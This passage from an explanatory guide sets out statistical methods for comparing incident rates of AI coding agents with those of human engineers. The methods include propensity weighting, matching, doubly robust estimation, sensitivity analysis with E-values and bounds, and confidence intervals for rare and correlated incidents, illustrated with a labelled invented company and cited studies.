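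The first three rows match the standardised rates exactly, because the scores come from the same three strata. Thirty characteristics would leave no usable strata, but the evaluator could calculate the weights the same way.

Large weights make the result depend on a few tasks. In the first row, the agent's 25 incidents on complex changes count as 325 of its 500 weighted incidents, and one more would add 13. An approximation by the statistician Leslie Kish, which Li and colleagues use, roughly estimates how many equally weighted tasks would carry the same information. It divides the square of the sum of the weights by the sum of their squares, so it can be calculated before anyone looks at incidents. Under the all-task weights, the agent's 20,000 changes carry about as much information as 9,900 equally weighted ones. The approximation assumes outcomes vary equally across tasks, so it understates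 the loss of information here, where the largest weights fall on the riskiest changes.

Much worse cases occur in real data. Li and colleagues compared health spending by White and Asian Americans in a 2009 survey, using inverse probability weights to balance 31 characteristics. One Asian woman with an extremely high body mass index received almost a third of the total weight of the 1,446 Asian respondents. Weighting made the groups less balanced, and the estimated difference in spending was $2,253, compared with $1,274 under overlap weights.

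Overlap weights avoid this problem because they never exceed 1. Each task's weight is the probability that it would have gone to the other side, so tasks with scores near 0.5 count most. At the invented company, the weighted population is 51% routine, 41% moderate and 7% complex changes, a mix that differs from both the agent's present work and the engineers'. The agent's incident rate on this mix is 25% higher than the engineers'.

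Li and colleagues argue that an overlap population is often worth studying in its own right. In medicine it consists largely of patients whose treatment doctors disagree about, and research on them may be the most useful. For agents it consists of tasks that users sometimes delegate and sometimes keep, so the ratio of 1.25 could help a manager write guidance on borderline tasks. The ratio does not show whether the agent's present use is safe. An evaluator who reports it should describe the mix of tasks, because few readers will know what an overlap population is.

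### Checking balance

Before looking at incidents, the evaluator should check that the weights have made the two sides alike. The usual measure is the standardised mean difference, which Wan (2024), in *Propensity Score Matching*, defines for each characteristic as

$$
d = \frac{\bar{x}_1 - \bar{x}_0}{\sqrt{(s_1^2 + s_0^2)/2}}
$$

Here $\bar{x}_1$ and $\bar{x}_0$ are the characteristic's averages on the agent's and people's tasks, and $s_1^2$ and $s_0^2$ are its variances. A common rule of thumb is that balance is acceptable if $d$ is between −0.1 and 0.1. In the invented company's raw data, $d$ is 1.50 for being routine, −0.73 for being moderate and −0.80 for being complex. All three values of $d$ are zero after any of the four weightings.

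The rule needs judgement when there are few tasks. Even in a randomised trial with 200 tasks on each side, chance would push the difference in a given characteristic past 0.1 about a third of the time. A good result can also be uninformative. Li and colleagues proved that when the scores come from a logistic regression, overlap weights exactly balance the average of every characteristic in the model, even if the model is wrong. The evaluator should therefore check combinations of characteristics that the model left out. If these are unbalanced, the evaluator can add them and fit the scores again, which does no harm as long as nobody has looked at the incidents.

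### When some tasks have no counterpart

If the company never lets the agent make permanent changes, tasks that require them have a true propensity score of 0, and the weight $1/e$ is undefined. A regression can obscure this by giving such tasks a small positive score based on their other characteristics. The evaluator should plot the scores for the agent's tasks and people's tasks on one scale, and also count how many tasks of each important kind the agent and people did.

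A common remedy is to discard tasks with extreme scores, for instance below 0.1 or above 0.9, but this can change the question being answered. At the invented company, it would remove all 6,500 complex changes, whose score is 0.08. On the remaining tasks, the agent would have 175 incidents and the engineers 168, so the ratio would fall from 1.38 for all tasks to 1.04. The agent would look nearly as safe as the engineers because the cut-off had removed the work it does worst. The exact cut-off can matter too. When Li and colleagues compared White and Hispanic Americans' health spending, the estimated difference ranged from $611 to $1,380 depending on where they set the limits and whether they dropped extreme cases or capped their scores.

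An evaluator who restricts the data should limit the claim to the tasks that remain. The report should state which tasks are missing, how many there are and how they differ from the rest. It should also describe the limits in terms a manager can apply, such as "reversible changes only". If the evaluator also uses an outcome model to predict results for permanent changes, the report should label the prediction as an extrapolation and present it separately.

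Matching agent tasks to human ones can exclude most of the sample. Dautovi and Wu (2026), in *VeeReview*, compared evidence of testing in open-source pull requests by agents and by people. They matched directly on a few characteristics rather than on a propensity score. Each agent request needed a human one from the same repository (a project's store of code), opened within 90 days of it and preferably similar in size. Of 3,760 sampled agent requests, 2,194 had no eligible human counterpart and another 102 had no usable size data. The final analysis had 1,454 pairs, covering 39% of the sampled agent requests.

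The agent requests in these pairs were quite different from the other agent requests that the study scored.

| | Agent requests in the pairs | Other scored agent requests |
|---|---|---|
| Link to a reported issue | 29.7% | 5.6% |
| Include tests | 32.5% | 45.8% |
| Accepted into the project | 55.8% | 79.4% |
| Written by OpenAI's Codex | 29.5% | 78.5% |
| Sampled agent requests per repository | 2.0 | 7.7 |

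The pairs represent projects in which both agents and people work. They leave out most projects where one maintainer directs an agent and nobody else contributes, although much of the sampled agent work came from projects dominated by agents. Weighting the pairs can't make up for the missing work, because it has no human requests to compare with. Dautovi and Wu therefore limit their claims to the matched subset and publish a comparison of the requests they kept and those they lost.

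Some of the missing counterparts existed, but Dautovi and Wu had excluded them. To keep AI-assisted work out of the human baseline, they left out anyone who had directed an agent in the same repository. A looser rule would have produced more pairs but let some AI-assisted work into the baseline. Other evaluators will face this choice more often as fewer people work without agents. A company can avoid it by including engineers who use AI tools in the baseline, if such engineers are its realistic alternative to the agent.

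### Doubly robust estimation

The evaluator can adjust by modeling incidents, as in regression on people's tasks, or by modeling delegation, as in weighting. Doubly robust estimation uses both models and, according to the guide *Propensity Score Matching in Non-Interventional Studies*, is unbiased if either is correct.

To estimate how many incidents people would have had on the agent's tasks, the evaluator proceeds as follows.

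1. Fit an outcome model to people's tasks. It gives each task a predicted probability of an incident in a person's hands, $m(x)$.
2. Add up the predictions for the agent's tasks.
3. Estimate the propensity scores.
4. For each task that a person did, subtract the prediction from the actual result (1 for an incident, 0 for none), and multiply the difference by $e/(1-e)$, so that the errors on tasks like the agent's count most.
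5. Add these weighted errors to the total from step 2.

As a formula, the expected number of incidents is

$$
\sum_{A_i=1} m(X_i) \;+\; \sum_{A_i=0} \frac{e(X_i)}{1-e(X_i)}\,\big(Y_i - m(X_i)\big)
$$

The second sum corrects the first. Suppose the outcome model leaves out difficulty and predicts the engineers' crude rate of 1.36% for every change. It predicts 272 incidents on the agent's 20,000 changes, which is far too many. But it also predicts 54.4 incidents on the engineers' routine changes, where there were only 12. Each of those changes has a weight of 4, so the correction for routine changes is 4 × (12 − 54.4), or about −170. The moderate changes contribute −20 and the complex ones +8. The total correction is −181, which brings the expected number back to 91.

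| Outcome model | Score | Predicted incidents | Correction | Expected incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 91 | 0 | 91 |
| 1.36% for every change | Correct | 272 | −181 | 91 |
| Correct | 0.5 for every change | 91 | 0 | 91 |
| 1.36% for every change | 0.5 for every change | 272 | 0 | 272 |

In the last row, both models ignore difficulty. Dividing the agent's 92 incidents by 272 gives 0.34, the crude ratio again. In practice, both models are usually somewhat wrong, so using a second model improves the chance of a correct estimate but doesn't guarantee one. The guide also warns that specifying two models doubles the opportunities for error. If both models omit the same confounder because nobody recorded it, the correction can't remove the resulting bias.

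### The dispute over matching on the score

Instead of weighting, an evaluator can pair each agent task with the human task whose score is closest and discard the rest. Analysts often set a caliper, the largest difference in scores allowed within a pair. A common choice is 0.2 standard deviations of the logit of the score. *Optimal caliper widths for propensity-score matching* describes early work in which Cochran and Rubin studied matching on a single continuous confounder. In one setting, calipers of 0.2 standard deviations removed 99% of the bias, while those of a full standard deviation removed 74%.

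Pairing tasks one to one can discard a lot of data. The invented company has only 4,000 routine changes by engineers to pair with the agent's 16,000, so it could form at most 8,000 pairs across all its changes. At the company's rates, the agent would have about 68 incidents in these pairs and the engineers 55, a ratio of 1.24. If the evaluator wanted the ratio for the agent's present tasks, which is 1.01, this result would be too high, because the matching would have dropped three quarters of the agent's routine changes, where it does best.

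Another objection to matching on the score, from King and Nielsen, is that tasks with the same score can be very different, such as a small fix to fragile code and a large addition to well-tested code. Matching on the score therefore imitates an experiment that assigns each task by a coin flip, while matching on the characteristics imitates a better experiment, which first pairs similar tasks and then flips a coin within each pair.

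King and Nielsen also argue that matching on the score can make balance worse. Once the two sides are balanced on average, a tighter caliper discards tasks roughly at random, which increases imbalance. In their smallest example, two groups each contain one man and one woman, so they are perfectly balanced. If one person is dropped at random from each group, then half the time the two people left are a man and a woman. In simulated data, King and Nielsen estimated one effect with 512 different regression models. As they tightened the caliper, the estimates first drew closer together and then spread apart, so an analyst who picked the largest could exaggerate the effect more and more. When they matched directly on the characteristics instead, the estimates kept converging. They found similar patterns in most of the more than 20 real data sets they examined.

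Wan replies that the differences within pairs are due to chance and go in both directions, so they cancel out over many pairs. King and Nielsen measured imbalance by absolute distance, which cannot cancel out because it is never negative. In Wan's own simulations, the signed difference between the groups stayed near zero as the caliper shrank, although large differences in individual samples became more common. Wan also sees no reason to keep tightening a caliper after the groups are balanced. He attributes the reported bias to picking the largest of 512 estimates, which would bias any method. An analyst can avoid this bias by committing to one reasonable model in advance.

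Chance differences cause no bias on average, as Wan says, but an evaluator has only one set of records and may be unlucky in it, which worries King and Nielsen. A simulation study by Maruo, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2025), *Instability of estimation results based on caliper matching with propensity scores*, partly supports this worry for small samples. They matched each simulated data set of 100 to 400 cases 100 times, changing only the random order in which they formed the pairs. In the worst setting, the middle 95% of the odds ratios from a single data set typically spanned a range 1.25 wide, enough to make a harmful treatment look beneficial. The results were less stable when the score predicted treatment very well. They recommend matching from the lowest score to the highest, or taking the median estimate over many random orders, and choosing the method in advance.

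King and Nielsen do not extend their criticism to weighting, stratifying or regression with the score, so a company with complete records can avoid the dispute by using weights. Matching is still useful when outcomes take a lot of work to measure, for instance if a judge has to read every change to see whether it caused a fault. The evaluator could then match exactly on difficulty and other important characteristics first, use the score for the rest, and stop tightening the caliper once the groups are balanced.

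### When incidents are few but decisions are many

Propensity scores suit rare incidents because the score model is fitted to users' decisions about who gets each task, so it doesn't need many incidents. The invented company's engineers had 272 incidents, so an outcome model with thirty characteristics and their combinations would mostly fit noise. The score model can be fitted to 40,000 decisions, 20,000 that gave the task to an agent and 20,000 that gave it to an engineer. For small data sets, *Pharmacoepidemiological Evaluation in Prostate Cancer* suggests adjusting for one score instead of many separate variables, since each added variable tends to widen the confidence intervals.

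Propensity scores also make it easier to keep the incident results from influencing how the analysis is done. One person can fit the score, choose the weights and check balance using a file with no incident data, and write all of this into the protocol before anyone opens the incident records.

Including many task characteristics in the propensity score can't make up for having few incidents, though. However well the company models delegation, its estimate for complex changes still depends on the agent's 25 incidents.

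If users have given a new agent only 150 tasks, there are too few delegations to estimate a detailed propensity score, but the engineers may have years of incidents on record. The evaluator should then rely mainly on an outcome model fitted to the engineers' work.

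## Testing whether hidden differences could explain the result

Standardisation and propensity weighting can balance only the characteristics that a company records, but users also act on things they never write down. An engineer may keep a change rather than give it to the agent because the system it affects broke twice last spring, because the request is vague, or because the agent handled a similar one badly a month ago. Two changes with the same difficulty label and the same propensity score can therefore carry different risks, a problem statisticians call unmeasured confounding.

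In *Confounding-Robust Deferral Policy Learning*, Gao and Yin (2023) study how to divide decisions between people and AI when the people know things that aren't in the records. Their examples include doctors who act on what they see at the bedside and customer service staff who offer compensation partly according to how upset a caller sounds. They use a small calculation to show how such knowledge can mislead an analyst.

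In a medical example, a treatment gives half of all patients 2 points of benefit and the other half none. Going untreated gives the second half 1 point and the first half none. Doctors can partly tell the two halves apart and choose correctly 80% of the time, so the average benefit is 1.2 points. The records don't show which half a patient belongs to, only that treated patients gained 1.6 points on average. An analyst who assumed that average would hold for all patients would replace the doctors' choices with a rule to treat everybody, expecting 1.6 points and getting 1.0. A company makes the same mistake if it sees an agent do well on the changes engineers picked for it and concludes that the agent should get all changes.

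The company can't check that conclusion against its records, because each change has only one author. This is a version of the selective labels problem that Ben-Michael and colleagues faced with bail decisions. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) explains that the cases with known outcomes are not a random sample, because the decision-makers' choices determined which outcomes anyone would see. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) notes that many methods for such data assume that past decisions depended only on recorded characteristics. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives a single answer under a similar assumption, but only a range when the decision-maker sees information that the records lack.

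### How far a hidden difference can move the ratio

In *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*, Ding and VanderWeele (2015) worked out how much a hidden characteristic of a given strength can distort a ratio of two rates. Their formula has two inputs, both for tasks with the same recorded characteristics.

- The imbalance, $a$, is the largest number of times more common that any level of the hidden characteristic is on one side than on the other. If 30% of the engineers' changes and 10% of the agent's involve a fragile system, $a$ is 3.
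- The effect on incidents, $b$, is the incident rate at the riskiest level of the hidden characteristic divided by the rate at the safest level, with the same author doing the work. If this ratio differs between the agent and people, $b$ is the larger of the two.

The hidden characteristic can then change the ratio by at most the bias factor

$$
B = \frac{a \times b}{a + b - 1}
$$

If $a$ and $b$ are both 3, $B$ is 9 ÷ 5, or 1.8. Dividing and multiplying the ratio of 1.01 on the agent's own tasks by 1.8 shows that the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.56 to 1.82. The company's records are therefore consistent with the agent preventing almost half of the incidents that engineers would have had on those changes, or causing over 80% more.

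The formula holds for any number of hidden characteristics of any kind, which is why Ding and VanderWeele describe the analysis in their title as being without assumptions. They acknowledge, however, that choosing values for $a$ and $b$ is itself an assumption. $B$ is the maximum distortion, and the actual distortion depends on how common the hidden characteristic is. Suppose fragile systems triple the incident rate and are three times as common among the engineers' changes as among the agent's, in every stratum.

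*Invented data: the same two inputs, with fragile systems more or less common*

| Engineers' changes on fragile systems | Agent's changes on fragile systems | Distortion | True ratio on the agent's tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 33% | 1.80 | 1.82 |
| 60% | 20% | 1.57 | 1.59 |
| 30% | 10% | 1.33 | 1.35 |
| 6% | 2% | 1.08 | 1.09 |

In the third row, the engineers' incident rate is 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 = 1.6 times their rate on sturdy systems. On the agent's changes, their rate would be 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 = 1.2 times their rate on sturdy systems. The expected number of incidents, 91, is therefore too high by a factor of 1.6 ÷ 1.2, or 1.33.

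### Which direction is likelier

The table is calculated on the assumption that users give the agent the easier changes within each stratum. If they do, the true ratio lies in the upper part of the range, between 1.01 and 1.82, and the agent is less safe than the adjusted figures suggest. The company's records make this plausible. The difficulty users record on a change's label strongly affects whether they give it to the agent, so difficulty they don't record probably does too. Anthropic's survey of its engineers also supports the assumption.

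This presumption can be wrong. If engineers at the invented company keep the quick fixes in each stratum and give the agents the tedious jobs, the true ratio could be below 1.01. An evaluator should ask a few engineers how they choose which tasks to hand over before deciding which half of the range is more plausible.

Engineers who have had trouble with the agent may keep changes they think it would handle badly. Those changes needn't be harder for engineers, so the ratio of 1.01 on the agent's present tasks could still be about right. But the prediction of 408 incidents if the agent took over the engineers' changes would be too low.

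### E-values and their critics

VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, turned the formula round. Instead of guessing $a$ and $b$, the analyst sets them equal and calculates how large they would have to be to explain a ratio away entirely. For a ratio $R$ above 1, this E-value is

$$
E = R + \sqrt{R(R-1)}
$$

If a ratio is below 1, the analyst inverts it before calculating the E-value. The ratio of 1.50 on the engineers' tasks has an E-value of 1.50 + √0.75, or 2.37. A hidden characteristic linked to both delegation and incidents by a factor of 2.37 could produce this ratio even if the agent were exactly as safe as the engineers, but one with weaker links to both could not.

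Few evaluations of agents will produce a result as robust as Ding and VanderWeele's example, an early study in which smokers had 10.73 times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers. The statistician Ronald Fisher suggested that a gene might cause both smoking and cancer. The E-value is 20.95, so to explain the result, such a gene would have needed a roughly 21-fold association with each.

An E-value doesn't indicate the direction of the bias from hidden differences, so the evaluator has to judge that separately. Hidden differences could explain away the ratio of 1.50 only if users gave the agent the riskier changes within each stratum. If users gave it the easier ones, correcting for this would push the ratio above 1.50. The E-value of 2.37 is therefore relevant only to the objection that the agent gets riskier changes.

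A low E-value doesn't show that the agent and the engineers are equally safe, either. The ratio of 1.01 has an E-value of about 1.1 only because there was hardly any difference to explain. For such a result, VanderWeele and Ding suggest asking how much confounding would move it to a level that matters. A hidden characteristic linked to both delegation and incidents by a factor of 2.33 each could turn a true ratio of 1.50 into the observed 1.01.

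Critics object that E-values invite mechanical use. *Limitations and misinterpretations of E-values for sensitivity analyses of observational studies* points out that the E-value adds no information because it is a simple function of the estimate. *Use of E-values for addressing confounding in observational studies* (Blum, Tan and Ioannidis, 2020) found 87 papers that reported 516 E-values. Only 14 concluded that confounding probably threatened any of their main findings. The median E-value was 1.82 where the researchers thought confounding unlikely to matter and 1.88 where they thought it likely, so their conclusions seem to have had little to do with the size of the E-value.

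In *Are E-values too optimistic or too pessimistic?*, Sjölander and Greenland showed that E-values can mislead in both directions. They used the records of 288,253 Swedish cancer patients to test whether those who had used certain anti-inflammatory painkillers were more likely to get a psychiatric diagnosis. They assumed that 14 recorded characteristics were the only confounders, which made the true ratio 1.15. When they left all 14 out of the analysis, the ratio rose to 1.24, which has an E-value of 1.79 but was biased by only 7%.

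The true values of $a$ and $b$ were 9.93 and 261, so anyone who doubted that hidden factors could reach 1.79 would have been badly wrong. But an analyst who guessed both values correctly would have calculated that the true ratio might be as low as 0.13, and might have rejected a nearly correct result. These values are so large because they compare the most extreme combinations of 14 characteristics, which hardly any patients have.

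The same is true of task difficulty at the invented company. If the company had never recorded it, $a$ would have been 12, because complex changes make up 30% of the engineers' work and 2.5% of the agent's. The agent's incident rate on complex changes divided by its rate on routine ones, $b$, would have been 25. These values give a bias factor of 8.3. The actual distortion was a factor of 3.0, from the crude ratio of 0.34 to the adjusted 1.01.

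VanderWeele and Mathur (2020) reply to the criticism in *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values*. They accept that people have misused the measure and decline to set a cut-off for what counts as large. They ask researchers to name the hidden factors they suspect and to compare the E-value with the strength of the factors they measured. By that comparison, the E-value of 2.37 is not very reassuring, because recorded difficulty has associations of 12 and 25. A hidden characteristic would probably have weaker associations, though, once the evaluator had adjusted for difficulty. VanderWeele and Mathur also ask for the E-value of the confidence limit nearest to 1, which 33 of the 87 papers left out. The ratio of 1.50 has a rough 95% interval of 1.1 to 2.1, and the E-value of the lower limit is only about 1.4.

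VanderWeele and Mathur reasonably reply that, of 69 comparable papers without E-values, 52 did not discuss unmeasured confounding at all. An E-value takes a minute to calculate and is worth reporting if the evaluator also says which hidden difference it is about.

### Worst-case bounds

An evaluator can also work out what the records imply without assuming anything about how users choose tasks. If engineers had written the agent's 20,000 changes, they would have had between 0 and 20,000 incidents. The agent had 92, so its effect on the incident rate for those changes lies between −99.5 and +0.46 percentage points. Giving all 40,000 changes to the agent instead of to engineers would change the incident rate by between −50.5 and +49.5 points. With a yes-or-no outcome, worst-case bounds for all tasks are always 100 points wide and include zero, however many records the company has.

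The bounds are far more useful if we assume that, within each stratum, the changes users hand over are no riskier than the ones they keep. If this is true when engineers make the changes, engineers would have had at most 91 incidents on the agent's changes, so the agent has caused between 1 and 92 extra incidents. If it is also true when the agent makes them, the agent would have at least 408 incidents on the engineers' changes, and the true ratio for those changes is at least 1.50. Leaving chance aside, the company could then conclude that the agent is no safer than engineers on its present work and at least 50% worse on theirs. Managers can debate this assumption without knowing any statistics, which is harder with a value for $a$.

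If that assumption is too strong, the evaluator can instead assume a limit on how much hidden knowledge affects users' choices. *Nonparametric Bounds and Sensitivity Analysis of Treatment Effects* (2015) recommends this kind of approach when analysts suspect many hidden factors and can't name one to model. Gao and Yin put the limit on the odds of each choice. In their example, every patient appears from the records to have even odds of treatment, but the doctors' private knowledge makes the real odds four to one for half of the patients and one to four for the rest. An analyst who allows for a fourfold shift finds that treating everybody might yield as little as 1.0 points. The doctors' choices yield 1.2, so a cautious analyst would let the doctors keep deciding whom to treat.

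The width of the bounds also shows where more data would help most. *Hidden Tails* (2026), which applies bounds to rare and severe losses, ranks missing outcomes by how much uncertainty learning each one would remove relative to its cost. A company could use a similar ranking to decide which kinds of change to assign at random temporarily.

### Negative controls

Bounds and E-values show how much a hidden difference could affect the result, but not whether one exists. Negative control outcomes, which can reveal uneven recording, can also provide some evidence of a hidden difference. After the same adjustment used for incidents, these outcomes should be equally common following the agent's changes and the engineers' changes.

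The invented company could count outages that hit the same service within 30 days of a change but began in code or hardware that the change didn't touch. Suppose such outages follow 1.2% of the agent's changes and 1.8% of the engineers', after weighting to the agent's case mix. The engineers' changes are unlikely to have caused these outages, so the engineers probably work on more fragile services than the agent does, even within the same stratum. That would put the true ratio above 1.01. But multiplying 1.01 by 1.5, the ratio of the two outage rates, would be wrong because fragility may affect these outages more or less than it affects incidents.

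In *The Illusion of Intervention*, Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) say that a good negative control must be unaffected by the treatment and must depend on the hidden characteristics that worry the evaluator. They used negative controls to test experiments on simulated people. A language model plays the same person in conversations with two different AI agents, and the researchers then ask about traits that no conversation could change, such as race. If the answers differ between the two conversations, the model has in effect played two different people.

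Either condition can fail at a software company. An agent's change might overload a neighbouring service and so help cause an outage in code that the agent never touched. Outages may also be unrelated to how vague a request was, in which case outage rates could be equal even if users keep the vague requests for themselves. Lin and colleagues warn that a control only weakly related to the hidden characteristics makes the bias look smaller than it is. Rare outages cause a similar problem, because a company with five outages each for agents and humans could detect only very large differences.

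Once a negative control reveals a hidden difference, the evaluator should try to record it. Lin and colleagues specified further traits for their simulated people and repeated the test. Traits relevant to the experiment reduced the bias, while less relevant ones did so inconsistently and sometimes increased it. The company could add each service's past outages to the propensity score. It could also ask users to note why they are delegating or keeping each change when they assign it. This takes a few seconds per change and records the users' reasons, which the other records leave out.

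### How well adjustment has matched experiments

The most direct test of adjustment is to compare its estimates with the results of randomised experiments. This has been done for the job-training programme and for large collections of experiments in advertising and medicine, where the results are more mixed.

*A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement* (Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues, 2018) used 15 American advertising experiments at Facebook. The researchers knew each campaign's true effect because Facebook had withheld the ads from a random control group. They then set the control group aside and compared users who had seen the ads with users who had not, adjusting by matching and regression as an analyst without an experiment would. They found that these methods overestimated how well the ads worked. In half of the studies, the estimated increase in purchases was off by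 a factor of three whichever method they used.

More data and better algorithms did not solve the problem. Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022) repeated the exercise in *Close Enough?* with 663 experiments and more than 5,000 characteristics of each user. One of their methods was double machine learning, a flexible relative of doubly robust estimation. For outcomes such as purchases, the median estimated increase from a campaign was 5% in the experiments, 24% with double machine learning and 64% with stratification by propensity score. Facebook's system chooses who sees an ad partly by predicting who will respond, and the researchers did not have the details of the auctions in which it made those choices.

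A more encouraging example comes from medicine, where researchers in the RCT-DUPLICATE project used American insurance claims to imitate 32 randomised drug trials (Wang, Schneeweiss and colleagues, 2023). The results of the imitations and the original trials had a correlation of 0.82. The correlation was 0.93 for the 16 trials whose design could be copied closely with the claims data, and 0.53 for the other 16. The researchers grouped the trials this way after the fact, and they had picked trials that seemed feasible to imitate, so a typical observational study would probably do worse.

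Estimates based on insurance claims came closer to the truth than those based on Facebook's logs, even though the claims contain far less detail. Why each person was selected probably matters more than how many of their characteristics were recorded. Most of the trials compared one drug with another, and a doctor choosing between two similar drugs often has no strong view about which will work better for a particular patient. Facebook's system, by contrast, selects people based on how they are likely to behave.

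Product logs from coding agents have the same gap as Facebook's data. They can record every command an agent ran and every file it opened, but not why an engineer gave it the task. When engineers hand-pick the agent's tasks, an evaluator should expect errors like those in advertising, even with thousands of recorded characteristics. When delegation depends mostly on who is free that morning, the medical results are a better guide. An evaluator can get closer to that situation by focusing on tasks that could have gone to either an agent or a person, as overlap weights do.

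Accounting for recorded difficulty alone changed the invented company's ratio by a factor of three, so if users also sorted tasks slightly by differences that weren't recorded, correcting for that could easily change the ratio from 1.01 to 0.9 or 1.3. A ratio of 5 would be much harder to attribute to hidden differences.

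## Uncertainty when incidents are rare

Chance can mislead an evaluator even when nothing is hidden. If the invented company's agent made another 500 complex changes just like the first 500, it would probably not cause exactly 25 incidents again. The evaluator has to estimate how far the agent's true rate could be from the recorded 5%.

### How far chance can move a count

The standard model for counts of rare events is the Poisson distribution, which assumes that incidents happen independently of one another. If the expected number is $\mu$, the probability of exactly $k$ incidents is

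$$
\Pr(k) = \frac{e^{-\mu}\mu^k}{k!}
$$

A Poisson count with mean $\mu$ has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{\mu}$, so a count of about 25 typically varies by 5, or 20%, and a count of about 2,500 by 50, or 2%. The precision of an incident rate, relative to its size, therefore depends on the number of incidents, and is lower with four incidents in a million tasks than with forty in a thousand.

An exact 95% interval contains every expected number that the observed count doesn't make implausible. If $d$ is the observed count, the limits, in the form that StatsDirect's *Indirect Standardization and SMR* gives, are

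$$
\text{lower} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\chi^2_{0.025,\;2d} \qquad \text{upper} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\chi^2_{0.975,\;2(d+1)}
$$

Here $\chi^2_{q,\,v}$ is the $q$ quantile of the chi-squared distribution with $v$ degrees of freedom, which any spreadsheet can calculate. For 25 incidents, the limits are 16.2 and 36.9. Over 500 changes, that is a rate between 3.2% and 7.4%, compared with 3.0% for the engineers.

The engineers' rates are uncertain too. If two rates are based on $x$ and $y$ incidents, dividing and multiplying their ratio by $\exp(1.96\sqrt{1/x + 1/y})$ gives the lower and upper ends of a rough 95% confidence interval.

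*95% intervals for the invented company*

| Kind of change | Agent's rate | Engineers' rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 0.20% (0.14 to 0.28) | 0.30% (0.16 to 0.52) | 0.67 (0.34 to 1.29) |
| Moderate | 1.00% (0.70 to 1.39) | 0.80% (0.63 to 1.00) | 1.25 (0.84 to 1.86) |
| Complex | 5.00% (3.2 to 7.4) | 3.00% (2.6 to 3.5) | 1.67 (1.10 to 2.53) |

Only the ratio for complex changes clearly differs from 1, even though the two separate intervals in that row overlap slightly. The agent's apparent advantage on routine changes could be luck, because the engineers had only 12 incidents there.

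Those 12 incidents also affect the standardised incident ratio, which is the agent's 92 incidents divided by the 91 expected of engineers. The exact limits for 92 are 74.2 and 112.8, so the ratio runs from about 0.81 to 1.24 if we treat 91 as fixed. That is reasonable when the expected number comes from a whole country's death rates, but here 48 of the 91 come from the engineers' 12 incidents on routine changes. Each of those incidents counts four times because the agent made four times as many routine changes. If the engineers had had 16 such incidents, the expected number would be 107 and the ratio 0.86.

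To include this uncertainty, the evaluator multiplies each of the engineers' incident counts by the square of its weight and adds up the results. This gives 16 × 12 + 0.1225 × 80 + 0.0069 × 180, or about 203, as the variance of the expected number. The approximate interval is then

$$
1.01 \times \exp\!\left(\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{1}{92} + \frac{203}{91^2}}\right)
$$

or 0.70 to 1.46. Routine changes account for 192 of the 203, so older records of engineers' routine changes would narrow the interval more than further months of agent work.

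### When nothing has gone wrong yet

Suppose the agent has made 20,000 changes without ever causing serious harm, such as permanently deleting customers' files. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, warned surgeons against concluding much from such a record. They recommended what is now called the rule of three: if no event has occurred in $n$ cases, and $n$ is above 30, the rate could still be as high as about $3/n$.

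The rule follows from the probability of a clean record. If each task has a chance $p$ of an incident, the probability that $n$ tasks are all clean is $(1-p)^n$, which is close to $e^{-np}$. This probability falls to 5% when $np$ is 3.0. The agent's rate of serious harm could therefore be as high as 3 in 20,000, or one in about 6,700. If the true rate were one in 10,000, the agent would have had a 14% chance of a clean record.

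Showing that the rate is below one in 100,000 would require the agent to make about 300,000 changes without causing serious harm, 15 times as many as it has made. If it caused serious harm once, the requirement would rise to about 474,000 changes. Even then, the company would have only an upper limit on the agent's rate, not a comparison with its engineers. If the engineers had also made 20,000 changes without causing serious harm, nobody could tell whether they or the agent were safer.

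In 2016, Kalra and Paddock did a similar calculation for self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating a rate of that size to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, over which about 96 deaths would be expected. Google's fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles at the time. Its successor, Waymo, lists mileage for five areas that adds up to about 271 million driverless miles through June 2026, close to the 275 million in the first calculation.

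### Copies of one model share faults

All of these intervals assume independent incidents, and an agent's incidents often aren't. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) had coding agents write programs to one specification and ran the 48 that passed an initial screening on a million random inputs. On 429 inputs, at least two programs failed, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Most of the failures came from a few recurring bugs. The study repeated a 1986 experiment in which human programmers' failures also coincided more often than independence would predict, so the human baseline has the same problem to some degree.

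The programs came from several models, and copies of a single model can be much more alike. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (Beaumaster and Schrater, 2026) tested how well language models infer what a teammate is doing. Claude Opus 5.5 misread 11% of the teammates it had evidence about. If three copies erred independently, all three would misread the same teammate about 0.15% of the time, but they did so 9% of the time. A weaker model, GPT-5.4-mini, was wrong 32% of the time, and all three copies were wrong together 16% of the time. The better model made about a third as many errors, but a larger share of them were shared by all three copies. Using several models from one developer may not help much, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the errors of such models are especially strongly correlated.

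Confidence intervals are wider when several incidents share a cause. Suppose the agent's 25 incidents on complex changes came from five faults in the model, each causing five incidents, so the company has seen only five independent events. The exact limits for a count of five are 1.6 and 11.7. At five incidents per fault, they put the agent's rate between 1.6% and 11.7%. That range includes the engineers' 3.0%, so the one clear difference in the company's data is no longer clear.

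For example, Significance's *Stafford Hospital* compares two sets of limits for the same English data on hospital deaths. Under the exact limits, 34 hospital trusts had significantly more deaths than expected. Only 10 did under limits that allowed for overdispersion, meaning more variation between trusts than the Poisson model predicts.

Incidents also cluster by customer, because one customer may have fragile code or give the agent wide permissions. If every customer contributes $m$ tasks and the intraclass correlation between tasks from the same customer is $\rho$, the variance grows by a factor of

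$$
1 + (m-1)\rho
$$

With 100 customers, 200 tasks each and a correlation of only 0.01, the factor is 2.99. The 20,000 tasks then carry about as much information as 6,700 independent ones, and the interval is 1.7 times as wide as it would be if all the tasks were independent. The effect can be larger in language model evaluations, where the same question is often asked repeatedly. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for such evaluations, cites work by Miller in which standard errors that allowed for clustering were more than three times as large as those that did not.

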